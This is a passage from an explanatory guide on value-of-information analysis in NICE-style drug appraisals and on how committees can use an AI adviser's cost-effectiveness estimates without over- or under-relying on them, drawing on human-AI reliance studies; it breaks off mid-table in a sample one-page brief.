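EVSI = average of (best average net benefit after each possible study result) − best average net benefit now

Suppose a follow-up study could show whether the invented drug's effect stops with the trial, but couldn't tell a lasting effect from a fading one. There is a 20% chance that it would point to model C, and refusing the drug would then avoid a loss of £8,000 per patient. Otherwise the committee would fund the drug, as it would without the study. The study is therefore worth 0.2 × £8,000 = £1,600 for each patient whose treatment it can still affect. Multiplying by the number of those patients and subtracting the cost of the study gives its net value. Knies and colleagues count the losses of patients who won't benefit from the study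 as part of that cost.

### One model against three

The table gives the figures for the invented drug at a threshold of £30,000, with the specialists' weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the three models.

| Analysis | Value per patient | Value for 5,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| EVPI, model A alone | £42 | £0.2 million |
| EVPI, all three models | £2,590 | £13 million |
| Learning which model is right (EVPPI) | £2,200 | £11 million |

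A committee that knew the right model would fund the drug under A, gaining £10,000 per patient, and refuse it under B or C, gaining nothing. Model A has a probability of 0.5, so the committee would gain 0.5 × £10,000 = £5,000 per patient on average. Funding the drug now gains an average of £2,800, so learning the right model is worth £2,200 per patient.

The other £390 is the value of then settling the inputs too. It equals the weighted average of the three models' EVPIs, which are £42, £1,150 and £116. An adviser that ran a separate analysis for each scenario and averaged the EVPIs would report £390 and miss the £2,200, because each analysis leaves out the disagreement between scenarios.

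Few studies cost as little as model A's EVPI of £0.2 million, so a committee could reasonably conclude that no further study is worth funding. Knies and colleagues advise analysts to stop there when the EVPI is very low, which is sensible if the PSA includes the uncertainties that matter. Model A's PSA leaves out the biggest one, so its low EVPI is not a good reason to rule out further research.

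Even the doubts that model A does include are worth more when the other models are present. If errors in the inputs shift all three results equally, settling the inputs without learning the right model is worth about £900 per patient, compared with £42 under model A. The average net benefit across the models is much closer to zero, so the same errors are more likely to reverse the decision. (The £900 and the £2,200 add up to more than the total of £2,590 because either discovery might be enough to change the decision.)

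The £2,200 is not very sensitive to the specialists' weights. If the weight on model A were 40%, learning the right model would be worth £2,640 per patient, and at 60% it would be worth £1,760. Either way, a study costing a few million pounds could pay for itself. Across NICE's threshold range, the figure falls from £2,500 at a threshold of £25,000 to £1,200 at £35,000.

Real appraisals show the same sensitivity to structure. In *A Pilot Study of Value of Information Analysis to Support Research Recommendations* (2005), Claxton, Eggington and colleagues tried the method for NICE on six assessments, including one of screening for macular degeneration, an eye disease. They tested three assumptions about how self-testing would affect patients' decisions to see a specialist. The conclusion about cost-effectiveness was the same under all three, but the value of further research for one group ranged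 from £6.3 million to £30.5 million. They suggested that evidence about a model's structure might be worth as much as evidence about its inputs.

### Why committees seldom use the figures

Analysts have had these methods for more than two decades but rarely apply them. *Use of Value of Information in UK Health Technology Assessments* (Mohiuddin, Fenwick and Payne, 2015) reviewed 512 publicly funded assessment reports from 2004 to 2013. Of the 203 that combined a systematic review with an economic model, 25 used value of information, and only four of those estimated the value of a particular study. A later review by Espinoza and Gauthier, *Use of Value of Information in the Context of the Cancer Drug*, found 30 studies that used value of information among 693 reports from 2014 to 2022, though its breakdown by method adds up to only 26. The share of all reports using value of information was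 roughly 4% in the later period and 5% in the earlier one.

Three groups in the Netherlands discussed the reasons in 2014. One had 13 researchers, another five policymakers and the third seven people from drug companies. The country then funded some expensive hospital drugs for four years while registries collected data, an obvious place for the method, yet none of the five published cases included it. All three groups considered the method relevant, but they named many barriers:

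- The best study on paper may be impossible, because there are too few patients or because everyone already takes the drug.
- Some analyses took a long time to compute.
- Policymakers had limited knowledge of how to interpret the results.
- Nobody had settled who should pay for the research.
- The analyses often left out structural uncertainty, so they could give a distorted view of the doubts.

Company representatives also described a case in which decision-makers received a value-of-information analysis and then ignored it when deciding about further research.

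Lack of power over research can't fully explain why the analysis isn't required. The common explanation, that a committee can't commission research, was largely true of NICE at the time of the pilot. Its research committee existed to promote good questions to the bodies that fund studies, and Claxton and colleagues reported that the two largest, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, were less familiar with the method than the NHS's own research programme. A NICE committee can now make temporary funding depend on collecting data, which gives it real influence over what evidence appears. Yet Espinoza and Gauthier point out that the Cancer Drugs Fund, the main scheme of this kind, doesn't require the analysis either.

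Lack of time is now a poor excuse for not giving a committee the EVPI before it decides, except with models that simulate patients one by one. Once a good PSA exists, the EVPI takes only a few more lines of arithmetic, and an AI adviser can run both together. In the pilot, the teams that had built the models did the work themselves, and NICE had results about five weeks after approving the projects. Those results came after the committees had issued their guidance, and Claxton and colleagues thought it better to have them while the committee was still deciding. Missing data can still cause delay. *Adopting life-cycle HTA* tried to calculate an EVPI from public Canadian documents and found that they lacked 34% of the model's inputs.

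The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is hard for committees to interpret, partly because its unit is unfamiliar. People who tested a new risk table for Dutch and English committees complained that an EVPI tells them little without some idea of what size is acceptable. An EVPI of £13 million combines health and money, valued at the cost-effectiveness threshold, and could be misread as a cash saving for the NHS. At £30,000 per QALY, it is equivalent to about 430 QALYs. An adviser can give both figures, with the likely cost of a study beside them.

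The pilot produced a range of values that would help a committee judge whether an estimate is large or small. Further research on liquid-based cytology, a way of preparing cervical screening samples, was worth at most £2.8 million, so Claxton and colleagues gave it low priority even though the original assessment had recommended it. For drugs that prevent further strokes, the maximum was £865 million. These comparisons work only if everyone uses the same threshold, which NICE's committees did not. They also depend on guesses about how many patients the evidence will help. The pilot's 15-year horizon would have been too short for aspirin, and its count of flu patients might have been far too low, since people with mild symptoms could start seeing their doctors once a drug was available.

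Committee members who doubt the model behind an EVPI are also right to give it little weight, as one committee did with the 81% probability for dasatinib. A better chart or more training wouldn't solve this problem. In *Implementation Barriers to Value of Information Analysis in Health Technology Decision Making*, Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues followed an analysis through a real Dutch decision on breast screening. They found that some of the barriers came from how the assessment had framed its objective, built its model and handled uncertainty, not from the method itself.

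In 2014, some Dutch policymakers feared that nobody would do value of information analysis if it stayed optional. *A Roadmap to the Use of Value of Information Analysis*, by Grimm, Glynn and colleagues, reports that the Netherlands has required it since October 2024, unlike Australia, Canada, England and Wales, and Norway. Such a requirement doesn't ensure that committees use the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) that companies submit.

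### A risk table and a risk chart

Grimm, Pouwels and colleagues (2021), in *State of the ART?*, designed two tools for using these results in the decision. They first searched for existing tools and found eight, including the acceptability curve. Three measured risk, but none allowed for uncertainty outside the probabilistic sensitivity analysis (PSA) or clearly linked the result to a choice of action.

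The researchers showed drafts to 11 people: four academic advisers, four people from industry, two policy advisers at the Dutch Health Care Institute and one member of a NICE committee. They then used the tools in the breast-screening assessment and held a workshop with 15 Dutch participants, eight of them decision-makers.

The one-page Assessment of Risk Table gives the threshold, the number of patients, the ICER with a lower and upper figure, the probability that the treatment is cost-effective, the net benefit and the EVPI. Below these it lists the most important uncertainties, with the EVPPI for those inside the PSA and a manually entered expected impact for those outside it. It also records whether a feasible study could address each uncertainty.

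Some of those consulted worried that a number for risk would draw attention back to the doubts that analysts had quantified. Grimm and colleagues therefore made the EVPI cell turn red whenever someone enters a doubt in the second group. Here is a shortened version for the invented drug, first from an adviser that built only model A and listed its doubts honestly, then from one that built all three models.

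| Entry | Model A only | All three models |
|---|---|---|
| ICER | £20,000 | £26,316 |
| Chance of being cost-effective at £30,000 | 98% | 60% |
| Net benefit, 5,000 patients | £50 million | £14 million |
| EVPI, 5,000 patients | £0.2 million (red) | £13 million |
| Doubts outside the PSA | How long the effect lasts; large impact | None entered |

The red cell would stop a reader from taking the £0.2 million at face value, but it can't show how wrong the figure is, and the error may be small. In the Dutch model of artery disease, the EVPI was €535 million a year for the whole patient population, and three uncertainties outside the PSA turned the cell red, two of them with a large expected impact. When the team added as many of the missing uncertainties as possible to the model, the reported results changed only slightly.

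The colour could also lose its meaning, because every model leaves something out and a thorough adviser could always find an entry that turns the cell red. An AI adviser could find many, so it should enter only the doubts that could plausibly change the decision.

The Appraisal of Risk Chart has risk on the horizontal axis and net benefit or loss on the vertical. Each corner suggests an action.

| | Low risk | High risk |
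|---|---|---|
| **Net benefit** | Approve | Approve while collecting data, perhaps with a price deal |
| **Net loss** | Refuse, or negotiate the price | Negotiate the price, or use the drug only in research |

The committee places a rectangle on the chart and can stretch it when the position is unclear. Risk can include more than the EVPI, because members can move the rectangle to the right to allow for doubts the model omits. An adviser with only model A would put the drug in the "approve" corner, and the red cell would give the committee a reason to move it.

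There is no established threshold between low and high risk. For the artery drugs, the EVPI was about a quarter of the expected net benefit, and Grimm and colleagues judged the risk moderate to high. For the invented drug with all three models, the EVPI almost equals the expected net benefit, so its risk is well toward the high end. Comparing the EVPI with the cost of a feasible study would be a better test, because it shows whether the committee could do anything about the risk.

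The evidence for the tools is thin. The 11 interviewees were people the researchers could easily reach, the only live test was on a screening programme rather than a drug, and the study didn't measure whether decisions improved. One participant said the table "goes a step beyond what we are currently doing". Others worried that closer attention to risk would delay patients' access to treatment, and some weren't sure that their committees had the power to ask for research or a lower price.

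### Choosing between approval, refusal, research and price

A short calculation can check the action the chart suggests. Suppose 1,000 patients a year need the invented drug for five years. The follow-up study described above costs £2 million and reports after two years, and the NHS stops paying for the drug if the study points to model C. The table gives the total expected net benefit of four decisions, leaving out discounting and any cost of withdrawing the drug.

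| Decision | Threshold £30,000 | Threshold £25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve, no study | +£14.0 million | −£5.0 million |
| Approve now and run the study | +£16.8 million | −£1.0 million |
| Wait for the study, then decide | +£11.2 million | +£1.0 million |
| Refuse, no study | £0 | £0 |

At £30,000 the committee should approve the drug while collecting data. Waiting would cost the first 2,000 patients £2,800 each in expected net benefit. At £25,000 present evidence does not justify approving the drug, so the committee should withhold approval until the study results are available. Both results agree with the chart.

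If approval makes the study impossible, for example because patients no longer agree to join a comparison group, the choice at £30,000 is between approving now (+£14.0 million) and waiting for the study (+£11.2 million), so the committee should approve the drug without the study. Waiting could be better if the study were more valuable or produced results sooner.

Negotiating the price is another way to deal with the risk. Even under model C, the drug would break even at £30,000 with a discount of £8,000 per patient. The committee would then not regret approving it however long the effect lasted, so learning the right model would be worth nothing. A discount of £2,000 would cut the value of learning it from £2,200 to £1,200.

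Discounts don't always reduce risk, though. At £25,000, a £1,000 discount brings the drug exactly to the threshold on average, and raises the value of learning the right model from £2,500 to £3,000. Grimm and colleagues make the same point about their chart, where a drug that was clearly too expensive can become a risky purchase once its price falls. So the adviser has to rerun the whole analysis after each offer.

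### What happens in managed access

England's managed access schemes come closest to "approve while collecting data". According to NICE's *Managed access*, NICE first assesses whether data collection is feasible, could resolve the key uncertainties, and would not burden patients or the health system too much. An EVSI would estimate how much collecting those data is worth.

Demand for such evidence isn't falling. *Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes Following An Assessment Of Cancer Topic Suitability* (Paul, Wakefield and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the cancer drugs that NICE assessed from 2016 to 2024 and found that immature survival data was the most common source of doubt. Yet entries to the Cancer Drugs Fund have declined since a peak between 2017 and 2019, while the NHS has offered more flexible price deals. An Australian review, *The evolution of cancer therapies and their Implications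 for health technology assessment*, notes that most health systems prefer price deals to data collection because they seem simpler. A discount compensates the health service for the risk but provides no evidence of how long the drug works.

Committees often make little use of the data they collect. In *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access*, a report from NICE's HTA Lab, Claire, Adam and colleagues (2025) found that analysts rarely put NHS treatment records into the economic model when a drug left the fund. NICE's Decision Support Unit, an academic group that advises it on methods, added these records to the models for a set of past appraisals. Patients in the NHS typically died sooner than those in the trials, and often spent less time on treatment. The ICER rose by at least 20% in five cases, including one rise of 199%, changed by less than 5% in four, and fell in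 two. Claire, Adam and colleagues judged that the new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of 11 appraisals.

That suggests the data were worth collecting, but their value was lost because nobody reran the model. However, the records have no comparison group, so the unit assumed that the drug's relative effect in the trial also held in the NHS. For the invented drug, the committee needs to learn how long that relative effect lasts. A scheme that relied on this method could correct the costs and survival estimates without changing the weights on models A, B and C, so it would capture little of the £2,200. A longer follow-up of the original trial, with its comparison group, would capture more of it.

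Withdrawing a drug is also hard. *An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience* reports on seven focus groups held in early 2021 with 57 people, including payers, committee chairs, clinicians, patients' representatives and companies. Some thought the agreements had sometimes been used to delay or avoid a refusal when further evidence was unlikely to help. Committee chairs denied that the prospect of taking a treatment away biased them, but everyone involved knows that refusing a drug at the end of an agreement means withdrawing it. In the Cancer Drugs Fund, companies must keep paying for patients who have already started treatment, which eases the pressure on committees.

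Of the 25 cancer drugs that had been through the fund and a second appraisal, NICE recommended 92% for routine use. This doesn't prove that committees are unwilling to refuse, because the new evidence may have been good or the companies may have lowered their prices. But if the NHS would keep paying for the invented drug whatever the study found, the study would cost £2 million and bring no benefit. "Approve now and run the study" would then fall from +£16.8 million to +£12.0 million, below approval without a study.

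An adviser that recommends managed access should therefore name the study, the date its results are due and the result that would lead to withdrawal. For the invented drug, that result could be the gap in death rates between the original trial's two groups narrowing by a specified amount by year five. If no feasible study could produce such a result in time, the committee should choose between approving the drug, refusing it and asking for a lower price.

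## Using the AI's estimate in the committee meeting

A committee can receive a sound brief and still use it badly. Members may accept £26,316 per QALY because they have no other figure, or argue about side issues for an hour and never return to it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong AI output or handing an AI system a decision that people should make. Under-reliance means ignoring advice that is right. Both terms describe behaviour, so a member who distrusts AI but always votes with its number is still relying on it.

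### Algorithm aversion and human-AI teams

In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's habit of ignoring accurate recommendations from a machine. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people may do this because they have seen the system make mistakes, can't tell how it works, or overrate their own judgement. Other experiments found that people sometimes prefer a machine's advice, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. Still, a committee that will see the same adviser again next month may distrust it after a visible error.

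An early finding about teams that has held up better is that people with AI advice usually do better than people alone, but often worse than the AI would have done by itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people puzzles in which they chose the missing panel of a visual pattern. Each person answered alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of it.

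| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, and most of them would probably have scored higher by copying all of its answers. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

A committee would be unwise to copy every answer from an AI adviser, because some answers are more reliable than others. Members have little reason to second-guess the division of £20,000 by 0.76, but good reason to question a 50% chance that the drug's effect lasts for life, since few advisers have a track record with such forecasts.

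### When explanations help

Cohen and colleagues ran a second puzzle experiment with 100 people and an AI that was right 60% of the time. People alone got 25% right, and people with AI help got between 54% and 61%. Showing explanations, heatmaps or probabilities did not significantly improve on showing only the AI's answer.

The result was different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people answered them with an AI that was again right 60% of the time.

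| Shown to participants | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The people who read the AI's explanation beat the AI, although they still missed more than half of its errors. A likely reason the results differed between the tasks is that a reader can check a verbal argument step by step against the text of the question, but can't easily check a paragraph about a visual pattern. If so, an adviser's explanation should help members notice an inconsistency in the brief, but help much less with the forecast of how long the effect lasts, because nothing in the brief can confirm it.

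In other studies, explanations have mostly increased agreement with the AI without improving decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Some saw only the AI's prediction, and others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. People followed the AI significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but accuracy did not differ between the four versions. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions.

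About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw its prediction alone or with a neutral explanation, compared with about 23% with either persuasive version. The difference was not statistically significant, but no result favoured persuasion, so an AI adviser shouldn't use its brief to argue for its own number.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested a planning tool on nurses and shift planners. They liked the explanations, but these made no significant difference to whether they accepted the AI's advice. In a parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people agreed with the AI in 59% of cases without fairness explanations and 57% with them, a difference well within what chance could produce.

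Most of these AI systems were older or designed to make mistakes, and current ones would make fewer. Committee members would then see wrong answers less often, which may make them less likely to look for them.

### Confidence, hedges and frequencies

An AI's stated confidence can change how people feel about an answer without helping them judge it. In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), higher stated certainty made people more confident, but the type of explanation did not affect their confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where people and AI systems answered questions together, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. The quality of the explanation mattered a good deal more.

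*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and gives one reason for the weak effect on accuracy. In one experiment, people sensibly accepted more of the AI's high-confidence recommendations, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. Confidence figures help when the person knows something that the AI doesn't. (Marusich and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by three of the same researchers, in which uncertainty figures did improve decisions.) If the adviser is unsure about duration, a specialist who has treated patients with similar drugs can use that information, but a member with no clinical background can do little except ask the specialist.

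Studies disagree about whether hedged wording improves accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in 2024. Poelitz and colleagues write that the phrases lowered confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy, but Kim and colleagues reported that accuracy rose.

Hedging can make a committee member's judgments more or less accurate, depending on which answers the adviser hedges. Suppose an adviser is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a member accepts 90% of its answers, whether right or wrong. The member is correct in 74 cases, by accepting 72 right answers and rejecting two wrong ones. If the adviser hedges every answer and the member's acceptance rate falls to 70% for right and wrong answers alike, the member is correct in only 62 cases. If the adviser hedges only its wrong answers, and the member accepts 40% of those but still accepts 90% of the right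 ones, the member is correct in 84.

An experiment by Poelitz and colleagues shows how much the placing of warnings matters. A person told an AI which puzzle pieces to place, without seeing the AI's board. 210 other people read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had picked the right piece. When the AI's message was as brief as usual, these readers accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from correct ones. When the message described the piece precisely, and included a warning on turns that the researchers knew were wrong, readers accepted only 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of correct ones.

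A real adviser doesn't know in advance which of its answers are wrong. When Poelitz and colleagues instead placed the warnings according to the AI's own uncertainty, people deferred to the warnings but did not make better decisions. An adviser should therefore hedge the particular judgements that lack support, and say why they lack it. For the invented drug, "no trial has followed patients long enough to show whether the effect lasts" is more useful than "this analysis is subject to uncertainty".

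Hedging may also protect trust over time. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which confident people persuaded others at first but lost credibility when they were wrong, while trust in people who hedged was more resilient. That matters more to a standing committee than to someone who asks an AI one question. Poelitz and colleagues also cite evidence that people give more weight to the accuracy they observe than to the confidence an AI states, so the committee should see the adviser's past forecasts beside its current ones.

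Some evidence supports stating an AI's uncertainty as a frequency, such as "60 out of 100". In a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues, described by Rollwagen and colleagues, this helped people adjust their reliance on the AI and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour whatever fits one's first opinion. Age and familiarity with statistics also affected the results. By contrast, nurses and planners in Rollwagen and colleagues' own study often misread 95% prediction intervals, and the intervals made them less confident in their decisions.

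Frequencies did little better than percentages in LeClerc's road-salting game, and they can mislead when a probability isn't based on counted cases. "Fifty out of 100 drugs like this keep working for life" sounds like a count of real drugs, but the 50% for the invented drug is the specialists' opinion. The adviser should use frequencies only for probabilities it has calculated by counting cases in data.

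### What changes when a group decides

Almost all of these experiments tested people one at a time. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared 93 individuals with 92 groups of two or three. Everyone read profiles of criminal defendants from Florida, saw whether a commercial algorithm predicted that each would reoffend within two years, and made their own prediction. The groups discussed each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

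| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm overall | 60% | 73% |
| Rejected it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Followed it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Correct predictions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out and accuracy did not differ significantly. When groups correctly overruled the algorithm, they were more confident than individuals who did the same. Groups whose members had more varied thinking styles relied on the algorithm less but were no more accurate.

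*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment in which teams were less easily misled by a chatbot than people working alone. The researchers gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and a scripted chatbot that answered 13 correctly and six wrongly. Students first wrote down a private answer to each puzzle. Those who then worked alone with the chatbot got 69% right. Teams of four that saw the chatbot's answer before talking got 79%, and teams that talked before seeing it got 75%.

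The two experiments' results may differ because Chiang and colleagues showed people the algorithm's prediction along with the case, so no one came to the discussion with an independent opinion. The tasks and settings also differed, and six teams is a very small sample. A committee therefore can't predict from individual experiments how heavily it will rely on an adviser. The more general lesson still holds, since Chiang and colleagues' groups also changed how much they relied on the algorithm without deciding significantly better.

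Committees also have hierarchies, which experiments on individuals leave out. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who was told to prefer a different option. An AI system joined some of the discussions. The final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. An HTA committee may have a similar imbalance, for example between a senior professor and a lay member, regardless of what the adviser writes in its brief.

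### Recording a view before the number appears

Each member should write down a private view before seeing the headline number. Otherwise they may anchor on the number and adjust too little from it. Chiang and colleagues found this in their chat logs, where some groups opened by agreeing with the machine.

The evidence for this step is indirect. Every student in the experiment by Natali and colleagues wrote an answer first, so it can't show what would have happened otherwise. It does offer some evidence on when to hold the discussion. Teams that talked before seeing the AI's answer relied on it less and finished four points lower, possibly because they had only one minute left to consider it, while the other teams had two minutes to discuss it. The gap could easily be chance, but it gives no reason to withhold the number until the committee has settled on a position. The best-supported order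 is for members to form a private view, see the number, and then discuss it.

Before seeing the AI's estimate, members should record a probability for the disputed assumption rather than a vote. They can't work out an ICER in their heads, and a member who has written "reject" has a position to defend, whereas one who has written 30% can easily move to 40%. Cohen and colleagues found that people who were more confident before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to switch to it, with each extra point on a five-point confidence scale cutting the odds of switching by about 42%.

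Suppose nine members each write down the chance that the invented drug's effect lasts for life: 20%, 25%, 30%, 40%, 45%, 50%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The secretariat then reveals that the switching value is 31% at a threshold of £30,000. Six estimates are above it, and the average of all nine, 43%, gives a net benefit of about £1,840 per patient. At £25,000 the switching value is 58%, and only two estimates are above it. The chair can see that most members would fund the drug at £30,000 and refuse it at £25,000, so the committee has to discuss the threshold as well as the biology.

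Like the specialists who supply the weights, members must write down their figures before they see any economic results. If papers normally go out in advance, the secretariat has to send the clinical evidence and a one-line form first, then the economic results after members reply. This adds work, and a member who has read the manufacturer's press coverage may already have seen an ICER.

### Finding the assumption that decides, and changing it live

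The adviser should open the discussion by naming the assumption that decides the result. For the invented drug, it could say, "At £30,000 per QALY, the answer depends on whether the effect lasts after the trial." *AI, Take the Wheel* cites evidence that explanations improve people's reliance on AI more when they show where and why the AI might fail than when they describe its reasoning in general. The committee members interviewed in 2003/4 asked for much the same thing.

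Members will then want to change that assumption, and NICE has tried letting them do so during a meeting. *Development of a Transparent Interactive Decision Interrogator to Facilitate the Decision-Making Process* (Bujkiewicz, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes an Excel control panel for a model that ran in statistical software. A user could change inputs, switch assumptions or drop a trial from the pooled evidence, then press a button to rerun the model. A chart ranked the inputs by how much each changed the result.

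A NICE committee used the tool while appraising three drugs for psoriatic arthritis. The assessment team had prepared 31 scenarios, but these did not answer all of the members' questions. Members asked what would happen if two of the drugs worked equally well, if the cost of one drug depended on how patients received it, or if the analysis left out a trial whose patients might be unrepresentative. Running the model took one to two minutes, plus two minutes to redo the pooled analysis, and the committee kept talking in the meantime.

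The answers did not change the decision. Most members who replied to a survey afterwards were very positive and thought it very desirable to have such a tool routinely. Some found the interface hard to follow, and members who had seen it before the meeting understood it better. The text on the screen was also too small at first. The people who built the tool ran the pilot and the survey, and they did not measure whether the tool improved decisions.

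The full probabilistic model could take several hours to run, so the committee saw results from single runs with average inputs, and the team later confirmed the one relevant scenario. An AI adviser can avoid some of this delay by preparing a grid of probabilistic results before the meeting, covering the likely values of the assumptions that matter. Single runs remain risky when average inputs don't give the average result, as in the earlier life-expectancy example.

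An AI adviser can also take requests in plain speech, but these can be ambiguous. A member might say "take out the older trial" when the analysis includes two older trials. The AI systems that Poelitz and colleagues tested asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, and often repeated a person's vague description back to them. The adviser should state exactly what it will change, giving the trial's name or the old and new values, and wait for the member to confirm.

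Suppose a member thinks that monitoring would add £3,000 per patient to the cost of the hypothetical drug. The adviser reruns the model, and the average net benefit falls from +£2,800 to −£200. Any added cost above £2,800 would therefore reverse the decision, and the committee can ask a hospital pharmacist whether £3,000 is realistic. It shouldn't adopt that figure just because the result matches what some members already wanted. The adviser should keep a list of every run, with who asked for it and why, because if a committee tries ten versions and quotes one, its case is weaker than the quoted result suggests.

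### A challenge from outside the AI's work

The committee also needs to hear from someone who neither built the model nor wrote the AI's instructions. Second opinions are a common way to improve decisions based on advice, and *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) examines whether second opinions from other people also help those who take advice from AI. A second AI system is the cheapest choice, but it can make matters worse if it agrees with the first. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people relied more on panels of AI systems that agreed, sometimes too much. Disagreement made people less willing to follow the majority but did not necessarily make them more accurate. A second system is still useful for checking weights before the meeting, but members shouldn't treat agreement between two AI systems as agreement between two independent specialists.

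Committees sometimes ask a member to play devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people struggle to argue for positions they don't hold and can sound superficial, a difficulty AI systems don't have. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues gave the role to a language model in groups that already had AI advice. The 2026 paper reports that this approach could improve decisions under the right conditions by making teams examine the information more carefully.

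Lee and colleagues tested two versions of an AI system in group discussions. In one, the AI questioned the majority's view after every eight messages. Juniors were more satisfied with the outcome (5.1 out of 7, against 3.3 in the other version), and some found it easier when they weren't the only dissenter. In the other version, juniors could also send the AI a private message, which it reworded and posted as its own. This was meant to protect them, but they felt less safe and less influential than with no AI. Seniors discounted the messages. One explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

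Most groups still decided as their senior members wanted, so an AI system that raises counterarguments can make a discussion more open without changing its outcome. Dissenting members should speak in person, and the written probabilities help the chair find them. For the invented drug, the three members who wrote 30% or less doubt that the effect lasts, so the chair can ask them to speak first. They will probably argue better than someone assigned to play devil's advocate.

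An outside specialist should then answer a narrow question, such as what evidence would make model C more likely than model A. NICE's evidence assessment groups already do independent reviews, but a group that relied on the same AI system as the company would be a weaker check. The specialist should also challenge whichever decision the committee is leaning towards. If the specialist speaks only when members depart from the adviser's number, every challenge will push them back to it.

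### Minuting the reason

When the committee departs from the headline number, the minutes should give the assumption it changed, the new value, the evidence for it and the resulting ICER. For the invented drug, an entry might read:

> The committee put the chance of a lifelong effect at 25% rather than 50%, because two similar drugs stopped working within five years. On that basis the drug costs £31,250 per QALY.

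The evidence for doing this comes from past records rather than experiments. In nine of the refusals that Dakin and colleagues re-examined, the guidance did not say by how much the committee had raised the ICER. Without that figure, nobody can check the adjustment later or tell whether the committee also lowered its threshold for the same doubt. With the entry above, a reviewer could check the 25% against longer follow-up, and a company could dispute the comparison with the two drugs.

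The committee should also give a one-sentence reason when it accepts the number, such as "The committee accepted 50% because the specialists' reasons were convincing." If only departures require a reason, agreeing with the adviser is easier at the end of a long meeting, so the rule will encourage over-reliance.

### Signs that a chair can see

A chair usually can't know whether the adviser is right, so the vote alone doesn't prove that members relied on the adviser too much or too little. The chair can more easily observe how members reach their decision. In Chiang and colleagues' chat logs, groups used the algorithm's prediction as the starting point for discussion and as a tiebreaker when members disagreed, and both are warning signs. The other signs in the table come from the experiments above or from how committees have worked, and no one has tested the list on a real chair.

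| What the chair sees | What it may mean | What the chair can do |
|---|---|---|
| The first speaker begins with the adviser's number | Overtrust | Read out the range of members' written probabilities first |
| Members are split and someone suggests going with the adviser | Overtrust | Ask what evidence would settle the disagreement |
| Several members move to the adviser's weight without a reason | Overtrust | Ask what they learned from the brief |
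| Members treat agreement between AI systems as proof | Overtrust | Ask whether the systems used the same evidence |
| Nobody mentions the number until the last few minutes | Neglect | Return to the assumption that decides the result |
| A member dismisses a point because an AI made it | Neglect | Ask a specialist to make or rebut the same point |
| One mistake in the brief discredits all of it | Neglect | Have the adviser correct the mistake and rerun the model |
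| Someone calls the model "too uncertain" and stops there | Neglect | Ask which assumption is in doubt and what value they would use |

The written probabilities make the third sign easier to spot. If the three members who doubted the invented drug all move from 30% or less to exactly 50% after reading the brief, the chair should ask each of them why. One may have learned that the specialists had seen ten-year data on a similar drug, which is a good reason to move. If another says only that the adviser seemed to know, the chair should ask that member to go back to the clinical evidence before voting.

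## Writing the one-page brief and testing it

Some committee members will read only the first page of an AI adviser's report, so that page needs everything that could change their decision. Here is a complete brief for the invented drug. (The six specialists and the 500 model versions are new invented details, because a brief should give both numbers.)

> **New drug compared with current care**
>
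> **Result.** The drug costs £26,316 per QALY, based on the specialists' estimate of a 50% chance that its effect lasts for life.
>
> **What the decision depends on.** No trial has followed patients long enough to show whether the effect lasts. The drug costs less than £30,000 per QALY if the chance of a lifelong effect is above 31%, and less than £25,000 if it is above 58%. The specialists disagree about whether it is above 58%.
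>
> | Assumption | Cost per QALY | Net benefit per patient at £30,000 | Weight |
> |---|---|---|---|
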